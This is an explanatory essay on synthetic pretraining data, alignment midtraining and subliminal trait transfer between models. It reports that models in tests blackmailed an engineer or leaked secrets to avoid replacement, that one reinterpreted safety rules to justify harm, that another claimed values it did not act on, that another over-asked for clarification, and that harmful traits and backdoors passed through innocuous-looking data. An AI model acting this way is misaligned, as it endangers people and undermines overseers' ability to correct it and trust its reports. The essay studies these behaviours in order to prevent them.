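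Some of these gains may arise because the synthetic data resembles the tests. The table format raised the score on SQuAD, a question-and-answer reading test, by 18.72 points but lowered the score on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, from 9.25 to 7.66. Niklaus and colleagues therefore warn against confusing better data with data that resembles the benchmark. The same effect could explain why they found the best share of synthetic text to be 60–80%, about twice the share Kang and colleagues found by measuring loss on ordinary human writing.

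The two teams agree that the generator need not be large. In tests by Kang and colleagues, rewrites from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model beat those from a 3-billion-parameter one, but a 70-billion-parameter Llama did no better than the 8-billion one and sometimes did worse. Niklaus and colleagues found that 1 billion parameters were enough for most prompts. *Rewriting Scaling Laws* describes an experiment in which the developers trained the rewriter on the pretraining corpus itself, without an outside generator, and a 3-billion-parameter model still benefited.

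These results suggest that rephrasing helps mainly by changing how a text presents its content, and that knowledge from a stronger teacher model is not essential. A developer could therefore rephrase its corpus with its own model and avoid distilling from a third party's model.

### Saving human text or saving computing

A developer can be short of human text or computing power, and the two shortages call for different measurements. Kang and colleagues counted every training token, so their speed-up measures computing saved. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) assumes that computing is plentiful and human text is not. With 32 rephrasings of each document, data efficiency levelled off at about 1.48 times the baseline, roughly as if the developer had 50% more human text. Joining the rephrasings into one long document, or lengthening the original with inserted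 reasoning, raised the figure to 1.80. This approach uses more computing to save text, so it does not make pretraining cheaper.

*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes a method meant to get more from the same documents. The method updates the generator that rewrites them whenever the model in training stops improving, and rewards rewrites that stay faithful to the source and contain what the model hasn't yet learned.

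Some experiments with tiny models suggest the opposite. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) used DistilGPT-2, a small early language model, to write training text for models of 16 to 51 million parameters. Mixing its text in throughout training left an error that more training did not remove. Using the synthetic text first and human text afterwards reduced the problem, but the worst synthetic text still did harm.

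Kang and colleagues, by contrast, projected that their mixtures would reach a lower final loss than web text alone could. The choice of generator probably explains much of this difference, because a 7-billion-parameter model rewriting real documents makes far fewer mistakes than DistilGPT-2.

### Mostly and wholly synthetic pretraining

Microsoft Research released Phi-4, a model that relied heavily on synthetic text, in December 2024, eighteen months before Microsoft AI announced its human-data model. Phi-4 has 14 billion parameters and trained on about 10 trillion tokens. Abdin and colleagues built 50 kinds of synthetic dataset for it, totaling about 400 billion tokens before repetition. It outscored GPT-4o, which they call its teacher, 56.1 to 50.6 on graduate-level science and 80.4 to 74.6 on competition mathematics. It is therefore an exception to the claim by Chen and colleagues at Thomson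 Reuters that a student model typically cannot surpass its teacher.

Phi-4 was weaker on other tests. It scored 63.0 on IFEval, which measures whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, while a Qwen 2.5 model of the same size scored 78.7. It scored 3.0 on SimpleQA, down from 7.6 for its predecessor. Abdin and colleagues say that pretrained models are generally not good at following instructions, so at that stage they avoided tests that require an exact answer format.

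*Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) reports that the developers of Phi-4-Mini, a smaller model than Phi-4, generated a substantial amount of data for the later stages of training to improve instruction following. They evidently thought this skill depended on what the synthetic data contained. Factual knowledge may depend on it too, since Phi-4's data concentrated on reasoning, whereas Moonshot AI's rephrased encyclopedia text raised SimpleQA scores.

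Human text was still essential to Phi-4. Its synthetic documents were derived from human sources, and small errors in those sources could make the documents much worse. Abdin and colleagues also found questions written by people "substantially more effective" than synthetic ones.

The models in *It's All Training* were trained on synthetic text alone, from a corpus called SYNTH. Pleias, the company that built SYNTH, ran a controlled comparison, though it was testing its own dataset. It trained three 600-million-parameter models with the same design and amount of compute: one on SYNTH, one on English Wikipedia for about 17 epochs, and one on educational PDFs for slightly more than one epoch.

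The two models trained on human text could not give valid multiple-choice answers until Pleias fine-tuned them. The SYNTH model had no fine-tuning, yet it scored 16–17 points higher than they did on multiple-choice questions and 11–14 points higher on open-ended tasks. Heavy repetition may have lowered the Wikipedia model's scores, but it can't explain the PDF model's result.

Niklaus and colleagues got a very different result for the same corpus, with SYNTH scoring 10.03, below high-quality filtered web text at 11.82. They trained on fewer tokens and used tests in which the model continues a text after three examples, whereas SYNTH consists largely of direct questions and answers. They were also promoting their own synthetic dataset, FinePhrase. Together, the two results suggest that SYNTH quickly teaches a small model to answer questions but is a weaker general substitute for web text.

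Its knowledge is also narrow. Pleias asked its largest model about Wikipedia subjects outside the source articles, and the model declined to answer 67% of the time. When it did answer, 62% of its checkable facts were right, compared with 82% for subjects it had trained on. OLMoE, a web-trained model with about as many active parameters, declined 7% of the time, and its accuracy stayed at 81%.

Pleias trained the models that generated SYNTH on examples from a third party's leading language model, so training on SYNTH is also indirect distillation from that model.

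The largest example comes from DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation and so benefits from the claim that synthetic data works. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) states that DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for a 20-trillion-token mixture, and that the open model Trinity Large trained on 17 trillion tokens from that mixture. The project shows that a supplier can produce synthetic text on this scale, but Arcee would need to train a second model without that text to show that it works better than well-filtered human text.

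### From 30 trillion tokens to 6 trillion

Suppose that a mixture of one-third rephrased and two-thirds human text reaches the same loss as human text with one-fifth of the tokens, the lower end of the range in Kang and colleagues. The 30 trillion tokens that Microsoft AI used for pretraining would become 6 trillion, of which 2 trillion would be synthetic. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so a model with 35 billion active parameters would save

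$$6\times(35\times10^{9})\times(24\times10^{12})\approx 5\times10^{24}$$

operations. At 40% of the peak speed of an Nvidia H100 processor, that is about 3.5 million GPU-hours.

Generating the 2 trillion synthetic tokens also takes compute. FinePhrase's 1.7-billion-parameter generator produced about 33 million tokens per GPU-hour, so at that rate the job would take about 60,000 GPU-hours. REWIRE, an older dataset, used a 70-billion-parameter generator that produced about 1.1 million tokens per GPU-hour. At that rate the job would take 1.8 million GPU-hours and use up half the saving.

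The weak point in this calculation is the factor of five. Kang and colleagues fitted the loss of their 1-billion-parameter models with the curve

$$L(D)=\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens, $E$ is the loss that remains however much text is available, and $B$ and $\beta$ set how high the curve starts and how fast it falls. If human text and the mixture differ only in $B$, the ratio of tokens they need for the same loss is $(B_{\mathrm{human}}/B_{\mathrm{mix}})^{1/\beta}$ at every scale. If they also differ in $E$, the ratio changes as training gets longer. A lower $E$ for the mixture makes its advantage grow, and a higher $E$ eventually turns the advantage into a disadvantage.

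Small errors in the curve also become large errors in the ratio, because the curve is nearly flat at the end of a long run. Suppose $\beta=0.3$ and training on human text has brought the loss to 0.1 above $E$. Five times as many tokens would reduce that gap to $0.1\times5^{-0.3}\approx0.062$, an improvement of 0.038. If that figure were off by up to 0.01, the true ratio could be anywhere from 3 to 9. An error of 0.01 is about 0.4% of a total loss of 2.5, and Kang and colleagues' curves missed by 0.41% on average when they used runs of up to 100 billion tokens to predict results at 200 billion. A 30-trillion-token run is 150 times as long as their longest.

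Synthetic text became comparatively less useful when Kang and colleagues increased model size while holding the data at 50 billion tokens. They say their trends need testing on models with more than 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens. The benefit of some kinds of synthetic text can also level off, as it did for synthetic mathematics near 300 billion tokens in a study summarised in *Rewriting Scaling Laws*. One data mixture's early lead over another can also reverse, as happened when Microsoft AI tested two mixtures of human data.

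One full-scale comparison is consistent with a large saving from rephrasing. Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, about half of Microsoft AI's total, and the two base models predicted unseen mathematical text almost equally well in Microsoft AI's test. But Moonshot AI also trained Kimi K2 with an algorithm that improves the model more per token, so it is unclear how much of the saving, if any, came from rephrasing.

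### Lower loss and steerability

A defender of human data could accept these savings but object that loss and benchmark scores do not measure steerability. Phi-4 supports this objection, because it reasoned well for its size but followed checkable instructions poorly. Kang and colleagues designed their question-and-answer prompts partly to teach dialogue and instruction following early, but they measured only loss and left robustness and alignment at large scale to future work.

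Supporters of synthetic data can reply that the money saved on pretraining could pay for the stages that do most to make a model steerable. For example, a developer could pretrain a model on rephrased text, then train it with Microsoft AI's program-checked reward for instruction following. This argument fails if synthetic pretraining makes later training less effective, and the loss measurements can't show whether it does.

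Developers can also build instruction following into the pretraining text, as Pleias did with SYNTH. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar step in a much larger run by the Korean company SKT. In the later part of its 8.2-trillion-token pretraining run, SKT mixed in examples formatted like supervised fine-tuning data to strengthen instruction following before post-training.

Pleias also tested whether further training could change a model trained only on synthetic data. Its 600-million-parameter model could not call tools at first. After about 1.5 billion more tokens, mostly synthetic examples of tool use, it scored 53.1% on a standard tool-calling test, 3.9 points above Google's FunctionGemma-270M. This shows that such a model can learn a new behaviour, but the comparison does not establish whether it learns more readily than one trained on human text, because FunctionGemma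 is less than half the size and differs in many other ways.

This degree of control takes work. Pleias had to design even the habit of declining to answer, so it made a fifth of the questions in the main part of its corpus call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge. It argues that without these questions the model would learn to answer everything. It also suggests that human text, at a large enough scale, might teach such habits without anyone planning them.

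## The case for AI-written data as a way to shape behaviour

Most human writing contains no example of a well-behaved AI assistant, because the people who wrote it had never used one. Where AI does appear, it often turns on its makers, as in novels and essays warning about the future. A developer who wants a model to accept being replaced will find few examples in human writing, but can have a language model write thousands. Pleias did this to teach models to decline to answer, and even Microsoft AI trained steerability partly on synthetic conversations. Supporters of AI-written data argue that it makes models more steerable because the developer decides what the examples teach, rather than choosing among those people happened to write.

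### From a written specification to a trained model

The method starts with a specification, a document that describes how the model should behave and often why. Anthropic calls its specification for Claude a constitution. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain how Anthropic turned it into a set of chats called "difficult advice". For each section of the constitution, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote and then revised a request from an invented user with a hard problem, such as settling a copyright dispute over AI-generated content. The model drafted a reply while instructed to follow the constitution, then rewrote it with the relevant section in its prompt. Anthropic removed the instruction before training, so the new model learned to answer this way without it.

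Most of the improvement came from the final rewrite. A model trained on the finished chats misbehaved in about 1% of tests, compared with 19% when Anthropic skipped the rewrite.

A developer can also turn a specification into documents. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Google DeepMind describes generating Reddit threads, blog posts, emails and research papers about a world in which its Gemini models have certain good traits. The team found it important to decide, before generating each document, which trait it should show, what action should show it, and how the text would convey the reason. A language model then criticised and rewrote the draft, and further steps discarded unrealistic texts and near duplicates. Researchers call training on such texts synthetic document fine-tuning, or alignment midtraining when it comes between pretraining and the chat stages. After training, the developer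 tests the model in situations the data did not contain.

Training a model on text about a character can change how the model acts. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small Llama model on different documents. One set explained a taste for certain cheeses as a liking for affordable things, and the other explained it as a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats expressing that taste, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, the first model also favoured affordable options in art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on economics and culture.

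Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of why this happens. If $A$ and $B$ are two values that could explain the fine-tuning data $D$, then

$$\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(D\mid A)}{P(D\mid B)}.$$

The chats fit both values equally well, so the last factor is 1 and the odds stay the same as they were after the documents. Training a network is not literally Bayesian inference, but the comparison also suggests that documents will fail when later data fits one value much better than the other.

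### Alignment pretraining

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added documents of this kind from the start of training. They compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models whose training text differed in its content about AI. The first trained on 500 billion tokens of ordinary web text and 50 billion of mid-training data. For the second, a keyword filter removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of the pretraining data.

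The other two models trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. Several language models wrote these documents as news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and science fiction, each showing an AI in a high-stakes situation. The AI takes the harmful action in the documents used to train one model and the safe action, often after considering the harmful one, in those used to train the other.

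Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the test, which has 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions each. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor and can give it the developers' goals or secretly give it the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered 2,671 of the scenarios, with about 2,800 documents per scenario for each of the two models. The other 1,503 had no synthetic documents. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action, in per cent.

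| Training text | Covered scenarios, before post-training | Other scenarios, before post-training | Covered scenarios, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 34 |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 | 28 |
| Unfiltered, plus misbehaving AIs | 51 | 40 | 21 |
| Unfiltered, plus well-behaved AIs | 9 | 6 | 9 |

All four models had the same post-training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and then training on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The last column shows results from tests with a prompt describing the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Documents about well-behaved AIs still made a large difference after post-training. The model trained on them made harmful choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model.

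A developer may not need to add the documents from the start of training. Tice and colleagues got the same 9% after post-training when they added a tenth as many documents in a short extra stage at the end of base training. That makes the method practical for a company that already has a base model.

The effect is narrower than the headline figures suggest. The documents closely resembled the test, and even the test scenarios they did not cover came from the same literature on AI safety. Stories about an AI behaving admirably in less dangerous settings, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, worked much less well. Scores for broad personality traits such as openness barely changed. The documents did not make the model better at following instructions either, and it scored 62% on IFEval with or without them. Average scores on seven benchmarks of general ability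 fell by up to 4 percentage points.

Other training can also produce a low score. OLMo 2, a model of similar size that had never trained on these documents, chose the harmful action 8% of the time with the same prompt. It is considerably more capable, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method is more efficient.

### Human writing about dangerous AI

These results are a problem for developers who rely on human text. A filter that removes AI-written text, like Microsoft AI's, is not designed to remove a human-written novel about a murderous computer. When Tice and colleagues removed discussion of AI from the training data, harmful choices fell from 45% to 31%, so the model had apparently learned some of its bad behaviour from human writing.

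That evidence has two weaknesses. A model choosing at random would pick the harmful action half the time, so the unfiltered model's 45% may reflect guessing more than a learned preference for harm. The filter also removed technical writing about machine learning, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of stories about dangerous AI.

The effect was clearer in a model that trained on the misbehaving-AI documents only at the end of base training. It chose the harmful action 74% of the time, well above chance, and still did so 43% of the time after post-training. Text about misbehaving AI can therefore teach a model to misbehave, although language models wrote the text in this case.

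Removing all text about misbehaving AIs might still be a mistake. The model trained on such text throughout pretraining ended up at 21% after post-training, better than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a bad behaviour may make it easier to target in post-training. They cannot fully explain the result, and they trained only one model of each kind.

A developer committed to human text could filter out discussion of AI, but filtering reduced harmful choices by only six points when measured after post-training. The developer could also pay people to write about well-behaved AI. Writing billions of tokens this way would be impractical, but Anthropic's difficult advice set has only 3 million, roughly 2.3 million words or 25 novels. Tice and colleagues and Kutasov and colleagues varied the content and form of their texts, but neither team compared human-written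 and AI-written versions of the same content. AI may therefore matter here mainly because it writes quickly and cheaply, and good human examples might work as well or better.

### Agentic tasks

The models in *Alignment Pretraining* were too small for agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. Anthropic had reason to study such tasks because, in tests, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid shutdown.

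Kutasov and colleagues think this happened because the company's safety training consisted almost entirely of chats. They argue that in an agentic scenario, the model relied on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in dramatic stories, most likely from science fiction. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude. They did not test the explanation directly by removing science fiction from pretraining.

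Anthropic trained its models on new stories in which an AI follows the constitution. A large set of these stories, combined with documents about the constitution, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though none of the stories was about blackmail. Fiction worked poorly in *Alignment Pretraining*. Anthropic's stories may have worked better because they described a character's reasons and inner reactions at length, but its models were also more capable and its tests were different.

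Training on examples of the right action alone had surprisingly little effect. Anthropic generated scenarios that closely resembled its tests and trained on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI resisted the temptation to misbehave. The average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also explained the ethical reasons, it fell to about 3%. The difficult advice chats did better still with about a tenth of the text, even though in them the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. Training on near copies of the test also risks hiding a problem without solving it, whereas the model trained on the advice chats behaved better in a broader assessment too.

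Anthropic has used these methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which never misbehaved in the agentic tests. But the company made other changes to its safety training at the same time, and it designed and ran the tests itself.

Li and colleagues, some of them also at Anthropic, found a similar effect in two open Qwen models with 32 billion parameters. The models acted as a company's email agent, discovered that they might be replaced, and could try to prevent it by leaking secrets or endangering an employee. Training on documents about a specification, then fine-tuning on simple chats, reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. With fine-tuning on chats that included written-out reasoning, but without the documents, the rates were 48% and 14%.

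They also tested how to write the specification. A model trained on bare rules sometimes reinterpreted a safety rule to justify causing harm. The older Qwen model did this in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed rules reduced this to 12%, and adding an explanation of each rule reduced it to 2%. Developers can compare specifications this way because AI can generate a matching set of documents for each, which would be slow and expensive with human writers.

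Google DeepMind tried the approach on Gemini 3 Flash, using chats about difficult advice as well as documents. The interpretability team chose four tests unlike the training data:

- A model playing a therapist talks to a simulated client, who tries to get it to endorse a delusion.
- An agent under strong pressure to perform can succeed by breaking a rule.
- An agent facing replacement or a conflict of goals can leak information.
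- An auditing model spends five turns trying to provoke a violation of a particular trait.

The chats improved results on all four, with gains the team describes as mild to significant. The documents helped on most of them, often adding to the gain from the chats. The team's first models trained on documents could list the desired traits but did not reliably show them in conversation, so a model's account of its own values is poor evidence that the training worked.

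### Durability under further training

Tice and colleagues continued training their finished models on 728 million tokens of Python exercises and multiple-choice questions, and the benefit of the documents remained. The documents did not consistently protect the models against harmful data. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips, all four models gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

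Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of constitution documents also persisted through reinforcement learning. But the tasks they used rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. They do not claim that their method would stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encouraged cheating.

Other researchers found that the benefit disappeared after further training. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 2,500 synthetic documents that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals. This model scored 76.8% on their test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40.4% for a model trained on compassionate chats. After 2,500 examples of ordinary instruction tuning, the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%, and after 5,000 they were 52.2% and 51.7%. The documents also contained about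 27 times as many relevant tokens as the chats, so the early lead may be due more to quantity than to format.

The order of training may explain part of the disagreement. Brazilek and Tidmarsh added documents to a model already trained for chat, while Tice and colleagues added them to base models. Google DeepMind also had more success when it started from a pretrained checkpoint, though it did not test this separately.

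Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, examined what happens when later training contradicts the documents. They invented a world in which an AI assigns trading runs to crews, either by following a charter of fair rules or by choosing the lowest price. They trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens about the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which both methods led to the same crew. When the two methods later led to different crews, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. After the team replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that put price above the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

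The conflicting examples can have this effect despite being only 2% of the data because the other 98% fit both motives and so leave the odds in the formula above unchanged. Suppose that a model following the charter picks the cheaper crew with probability 0.1 when the two motives conflict, and a model seeking profit picks it with probability 0.9. Each conflicting example then multiplies the odds in favour of profit by 9, and 164 of them multiply the odds by $9^{164}\approx10^{156}$, which would overwhelm almost any prior odds. Real training is evidently less decisive, since some charter-following remained. A developer who wants the documents to matter therefore has to check that later data does not contradict them, even in a small share of examples.

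The trained behaviour was therefore not robust, though the model was easy to steer towards a different policy. The change would be hard to notice in conversation, because the altered model still recited the charter and claimed to prefer rules to profit about as often as before.

The documents were also a weak substitute for demonstrations. In another experiment, the fine-tuning data demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. Charter documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model, but only from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The gains shrank when the team also removed worked examples of those two clauses from the documents. Reinforcement learning weakened the effect too. In a third model, the documents increased charter-following by 34% after supervised fine-tuning but by only 8% after reinforcement learning without written reasoning.

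Baines and colleagues used an artificial task and mostly trained one model per condition, and they expect leading developers to have better methods. But they cite an OpenAI study in which the effects of alignment midtraining tended to disappear during training for reasoning. Li and colleagues saw a milder version of this. With up to 80,000 fine-tuning examples that included reasoning, one Qwen model did about as well without the documents as with them, although both versions took so few harmful actions that the test could no longer distinguish them.

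### Unintended lessons

AI-written data can teach things that the developer did not intend. Google DeepMind wanted its model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, so it generated chats that showed this. Each chat was reasonable by itself, but together they taught the model to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?". The synthetic chats also contained no tool calls, and training on them sometimes made the model worse at using tools. This can distort a safety test, because a model that can no longer use a tool may appear to be refusing to misuse it. Mixing in ordinary fine-tuning data helped. Training on documents severely reduced the model's abilities in many early attempts, and the team spent weeks getting it to work.

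The team now uses a language model to search batches of synthetic data for repeated patterns, then counts how often each occurs. It found, for instance, that many replies opened by validating the user's feelings. Filtering out those replies and retraining reduced such openings from 26% to 20%, but had no clear effect on how often the model endorsed delusions. The team also found a stock plot in the documents, in which a critic of Gemini suddenly realises that the AI was right all along.

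The generating model may add flaws of its own. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4 write the difficult advice chats partly because Claude Opus 4, the larger model, was more prone to misbehave in agentic tests. Brazilek and Tidmarsh gave three models identical templates for their animal documents. Training on text from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite led to a score of 46.7%, compared with 38.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.3% for Grok-4-Fast. They trained only once on each set, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also graded the answers, so it may have favoured those closer to its own style. Whether or not it did, the choice of generator affected the result even though the specification was the same. A search like Google DeepMind's can help only with patterns that are visible in the text, so it would miss any trait that a generating model passes on without a visible pattern.

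## Do models inherit hidden traits from the models that wrote their data?

A student model can acquire traits from its teacher that the developer never meant to pass on. Some are visible in the training text, such as a tendency to give long answers, but others leave no sign that a person or a filter would notice. For visible traits, it seems right that developers should worry most about other companies' models, since Microsoft AI argues that an imitator stays tied to its teacher's design choices. Hidden traits, however, pass most readily between models that share a base model, and the teacher is then often the developer's own model.

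### Visible traits

In *LLM See, LLM Do*, Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024) measured the inheritance of visible traits in models that are now old. They had LLaMa2-7B and Mixtral-8x7B answer 52,000 ordinary instructions, then fine-tuned those two models and LLaMa2-13B on each set of answers. They compared each fine-tuned student with the same model before fine-tuning. Students trained on another model's answers changed more than those trained on their own. The average length of LLaMa2-7B's and Mixtral's answers more than doubled after they trained on each other's answers, and fell slightly after they trained on their own.

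Copying alone can't explain this, because two models' answers can't both double in length if each model only moves towards the other. Other measures also changed in unexpected directions. Some students became less socially biased after learning from a more biased teacher, and toxicity rose by 8% to 40% in five of the six pairings. One explanation is that fine-tuning on ordinary instructions makes a model forget some of its safety training, which could happen with human answers too. Shimabucoro and colleagues trained no student on human answers, so they can't separate the effect of the teacher from that of fine-tuning.

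The teacher's influence is easier to see when the student judges answers. After LLaMa2-7B was trained on Mixtral's answers, it agreed with Mixtral more often about which of two answers was better. It also chose answers from Mixtral-based models slightly more often (54.9% of the time, up 2.3 points). The student's base model still influenced its preferences more than the new data did.

A developer who can measure a visible trait can choose training data that shows less of it. Shimabucoro and colleagues generated several answers to each prompt with LLaMa2-7B and trained the same model on the least toxic answer to each. Its toxicity score fell from 71.7 to 50.7, compared with 68.1 when they picked answers at random.

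### Traits in number sequences

Selection of this kind fails if the trait isn't visible in the text. Cloud, Le and colleagues described such a case in a 2025 preprint, which *Nature* published in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They call the effect subliminal learning. Two later studies, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, and Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, repeated the experiment, which has five steps:

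1. The researchers give the teacher a system prompt such as "You love owls."
2. They ask it to continue short lists of numbers. One owl-loving teacher received 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, and began its reply with 654, 823, 571, 298 and 436.
3. A program discards any reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. The researchers fine-tune a student on the remaining requests and replies. It starts from the same base model as the teacher but never receives the system prompt.
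5. They ask the student for its favourite animal, in many different wordings.

The student named owls over 60% of the time, compared with about 12% for the baseline, according to *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news. Traits also passed through code and simple mathematical working.

Cloud and colleagues then used a teacher with harmful tendencies. They removed numbers with negative associations from its output, but students trained on the rest still gave harmful answers, according to a Japanese summary (Nature Asia's *人工知能:LLMの特性はデータに含まれる隠れたシグナルをつうじてほかのモデルに漏れ出すかもしれない*). This result matters more for safety than the owl result, although Cloud and colleagues call their chosen traits simplistic.

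More complicated traits can also transfer. In *Beyond Owls*, a 2026 follow-up, a student's accuracy at counting letters reached 59.8% after training on a skilled teacher's unrelated output. The best alternative, adding a tuned vector to the model's activations, raised accuracy only from 27.3% to 48.8%. The paper also reports the transfer of a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger. However, the students never performed as well as their teachers, and one of the harder skills transferred significantly only when the student was trained on the teacher's full probabilities.

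Researchers disagree about which feature of the numbers carries the signal. When Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers across all the teacher's replies, transfer to GPT-4.1 nano fell sharply, which suggests the signal lies in the sequences. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) got a different result with Pythia-160M, a small open model. They replaced every number in the training replies with a random draw that matched only how often the teacher began a reply with each number. These artificial lists kept 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5–36% in the larger OLMo-1B models.

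*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises a study in which researchers traced the signal to "divergence tokens", which occur at the rare points in the text where teachers with different traits would write different tokens. When the researchers excluded those tokens from training, most of the transfer disappeared.

### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about students that start from the teacher's original weights. Zhang and Chen (2026) give a short version of it in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*.

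Write all the weights of the shared base model as one long list, $\theta_0$. Suppose that training gives the teacher a trait and changes its weights by a small amount $d$, so that they become $\theta_0+d$. Let $z(\theta)$ be the model's outputs on the inputs used for distillation, and let $J$ be the table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. For a small change,

$$z(\theta_0+d)-z(\theta_0)\approx Jd.$$

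The student starts at $\theta_0$, so $Jd$ is also the gap between its outputs and the teacher's. If training minimises half the squared gap, one step of size $\eta$ changes the student's weights by

$$s=\eta\,J^{\top}Jd,$$

where $J^{\top}$ is $J$ with its rows and columns swapped. To compare the student's step with the teacher's change, multiply their matching entries and add up the results:

$$d\cdot s=\eta\,d^{\top}J^{\top}Jd=\eta\,\lVert Jd\rVert^{2}\ge 0.$$

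The overlap is proportional to the squared length of $Jd$, so it can't be negative. This means the student's step can't point away from the teacher's change, whether the inputs are questions about owls or lists of numbers. The overlap is zero only if the teacher's change has no effect on the outputs the student copies.

To get from the weights to the trait, suppose that the teacher acquired its trait in one small training step. Then $d=-\epsilon g$, where $g$ is the slope of the loss that measures the trait and $\epsilon$ is the size of the step. The student's step changes the same loss by about

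$$g\cdot s=-\frac{\eta}{\epsilon}\lVert Jd\rVert^{2}\le 0.$$

So copying the teacher's numbers either moves the student towards the trait or leaves it where it was.

A model with two weights and one output shows how loose this guarantee is. Let $d=(1,2)$ and $J=(3,-1)$. The teacher's output changes by $3\times1-1\times2=1$, and the student's step is $\eta(3,-1)$. The student's second weight moves the opposite way from the teacher's, but the overlap between the two steps is still positive, at $\eta(3-2)=\eta$. The theorem rules out a student step that goes against the teacher's overall, but it doesn't guarantee a close copy.

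The KL divergence gives the same result for small changes, except that it weights the outputs before squaring. When the student trains on sampled text, the result holds on average over the teacher's samples, but a single sample can have the opposite effect.

The argument breaks down if the student starts from different weights, because its outputs then respond to those weights in a different way. Call this new table of responses $K$. Even if the student's outputs happen to match those of the untrained teacher, its step is $\eta K^{\top}Jd$, and the overlap becomes

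$$d\cdot s=\eta\,(Kd)\cdot(Jd).$$

This is a product of two different quantities, so it can be negative. With $K=(-1,0)$ in the example above, the step is $\eta(-1,0)$ and the overlap is $-\eta$. Real models would also give different outputs before the teacher acquired its trait, which adds a term unrelated to the trait. If the two models differ in size, their weights don't correspond, and the overlap has no meaning. The argument for expecting transfer therefore doesn't apply to different models, though this doesn't prove that transfer between them is impossible.

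The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to a teacher that gets its trait from a system prompt, because the prompt doesn't change the teacher's weights. One proposed explanation for how the trait transfers in this case is that the prompt acts much like a vector added to the model's activations, and the student learns a similar vector during fine-tuning. Such a vector depends on how a particular model represents owls internally, so a shared base model should help under this explanation too.

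### From one step to a full training run

The theorem's guarantee covers only the student's first training step, but real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested what happens after the first step in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. It has ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. They trained a teacher on the digits, then trained a student with the same starting weights as the teacher to match only the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. Although the student was never trained on digit images, it recognised 55% of test digits, compared with about 10% for guessing.

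Of the student's steps, 78% reduced the digit loss, but only slightly. The average cosine between a step and the direction that reduces the digit loss fastest was 0.0075, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. When Kitkana and Arora removed this small shared component from every step, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the spare outputs as well as before. The slight overlap therefore caused the transfer by accumulating over many steps.

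Transfer can still fail between models that share their starting weights. Zhang and Chen trained networks on both digits and pictures of clothing, then retrained the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. They trained the student only on the teacher's answers about digits. In networks designed for images, almost none of the confusion transferred, because retraining the teacher hardly changed its digit outputs. In a narrow general-purpose network, the student made the mistake about 41% as often as its teacher. In their experiments with spare outputs, transfer also weakened once the teacher's weights had moved far from the shared start, where the approximation behind the theorem no longer holds.

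In language models, whether a hidden trait transfers depends heavily on how the developer fine-tunes. Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. They found no transfer when they trained all the weights, and none in Llama 3.1 at any add-on size they tried. The system prompt also mattered. One Qwen student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as training, but in only 12.9% when the test had no system prompt. Before fine-tuning, the rate was 8.9%.

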